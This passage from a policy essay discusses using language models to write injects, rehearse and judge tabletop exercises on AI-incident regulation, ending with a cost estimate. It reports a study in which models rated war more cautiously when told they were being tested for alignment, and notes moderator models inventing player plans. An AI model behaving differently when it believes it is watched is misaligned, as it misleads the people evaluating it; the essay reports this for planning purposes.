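Writing injects is the safer use of a language model. The main risk is inconsistency, for example if an email mentions the faulty update two hours before the developer releases it. Härer (2026), in *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, avoids this by fixing the events, evidence and timeline first and letting a language model write only selected text. The test exercise, an attack that began with a deceptive email and ended in ransomware, had eight events, six pieces of evidence and 13 timeline entries. It ran successfully in the teaching software, but one exercise doesn't show how often the text would contain errors. Planners could do the same by taking every fact from the ground truth document. If the scenario describes real weaknesses, they could run a smaller model on their own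 computers to avoid sending the details to an outside company.

Models can also help players prepare. Hays and White propose "micro-tabletops", in which one person regularly works through a short scenario with a model. A duty officer could use one to practise deciding which authorities to notify, provided a lawyer had checked the answers.

Planners could have models play the whole exercise in advance to find injects that lead nowhere. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, had a model play a tabletop about an AI incident in less than a minute, compared with 20 minutes or more for a small group of people. In their system, a second model can moderate and narrate what happens. When it did this badly, it usually repeated itself or invented plans that the players never stated. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but an invented plan is a serious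 fault in an exercise about legal powers. A moderator that has the health regulator "suspend the agent across Europe" would hide a gap in those powers that the planners were looking for.

The same researchers simulated a crisis between two fictional countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. When they told both models to avoid war at all costs, fighting broke out once. When they told both to put national interests first, it broke out 14 times. Following instructions this closely is useful in a war game. But if a model stands in for an absent regulator, the planners' description may largely determine how it behaves, so the exercise would reveal what the planners think of that regulator.

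Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, offer further reasons for caution. They gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions as American business students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of cases in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each menu had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. Part of the drop may be because the simulation with the highest agreement, a wildfire with FEMA as one of the roles, had only one round. Students are also a weak guide to how officials behave. More worrying for regulators, the models justified their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning. A model playing an absent authority this way would tend to yield the lead when the real authority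 might have fought for it.

Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war under various conditions. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the greatest influence on 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the greatest influence on 12 with it. Chupilkin did not test models playing regulators, or the effect of the word "exercise". But a model told that it is taking part in a rehearsal could easily be more careful than the regulator it plays, so planners should compare its answers with and without that information.

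Judging outcomes may suit models better than playing roles. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) reports that a specialised model agreed with three human judges on 500 decisions from 25 past war games about as closely as the judges agreed with one another. Its agreement with them was 0.87 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. But war games have established doctrine and many past rulings for a model to learn from, and disputes between AI regulators have almost none of either.

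Models could play the public more safely than they could play an absent authority. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) quotes an emergency planner who complained that tabletops usually involve "a kind of blank human". In this exercise, models could write hundreds of different calls from worried patients and bank customers, and the hospital's staff would have to find the few that reveal a pattern. If an authority is absent, one of its lawyers on the telephone is a better substitute than a model. If no lawyer is available, the authority should approve a written list of what it can order and how long each order takes, and the evaluators should not score its simulated replies.

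### What would it cost?

The estimates below are assumptions, given in working days. Both versions have 11 seats: the seven authorities, the bank, two hospitals and the developer. The small version lasts four hours, with one person per seat. It uses the injects at hours 2, 12, 20, 40 and 90 of the scenario, with about 40 minutes for each and another 40 for discussion. The large version is the full-day exercise, with a head, a lawyer and a duty officer (or their company equivalents) in every seat.

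| Work | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers complete the grid | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| Planning and writing | 3 × 10 = 30 | 6 × 60 = 360 |
| Players, including preparation | 11 × 1 = 11 | 33 × 2 = 66 |
| Controllers and evaluators | 3 × 2 = 6 | 15 × 3 = 45 |
| Report and legal checks | 5 | 30 + (11 × 2) = 52 |
| Tracking repairs for a year | 4 | 24 |
| Calls without notice | None | 8 |
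| Total working days | 70 | 590 |

The small version takes about three and a half months of one person's time, which costs €35,000 at €500 a day. The large one takes somewhat less than three years and costs €295,000 at the same rate. Both figures exclude travel and software. The small figure is plausible because it is close to what companies pay an outside firm for an ordinary security tabletop, but seven authorities in different countries could easily need more meetings than the estimate allows.

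Planning accounts for 61% of the total for the large exercise, so language models could save the most time there. If they cut planning time by a third, the total would fall to 470 days, though checking what they wrote would take up some of the time saved.

The small version leaves out the four injects about deadlines and thresholds, and because it has only one person per seat, it cannot test whether a duty officer knows what the head of the authority has promised. It still covers rival leads, conflicting orders, blocked information and one of the two gaps. That is enough for a first attempt, and the planners could use the results to decide whether the larger version is worth the money. Authorities that can afford neither version could still complete the grid. This would take their lawyers 14 days and identify both gaps, but it could not show whether anyone would issue the orders ticked as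 allowed.
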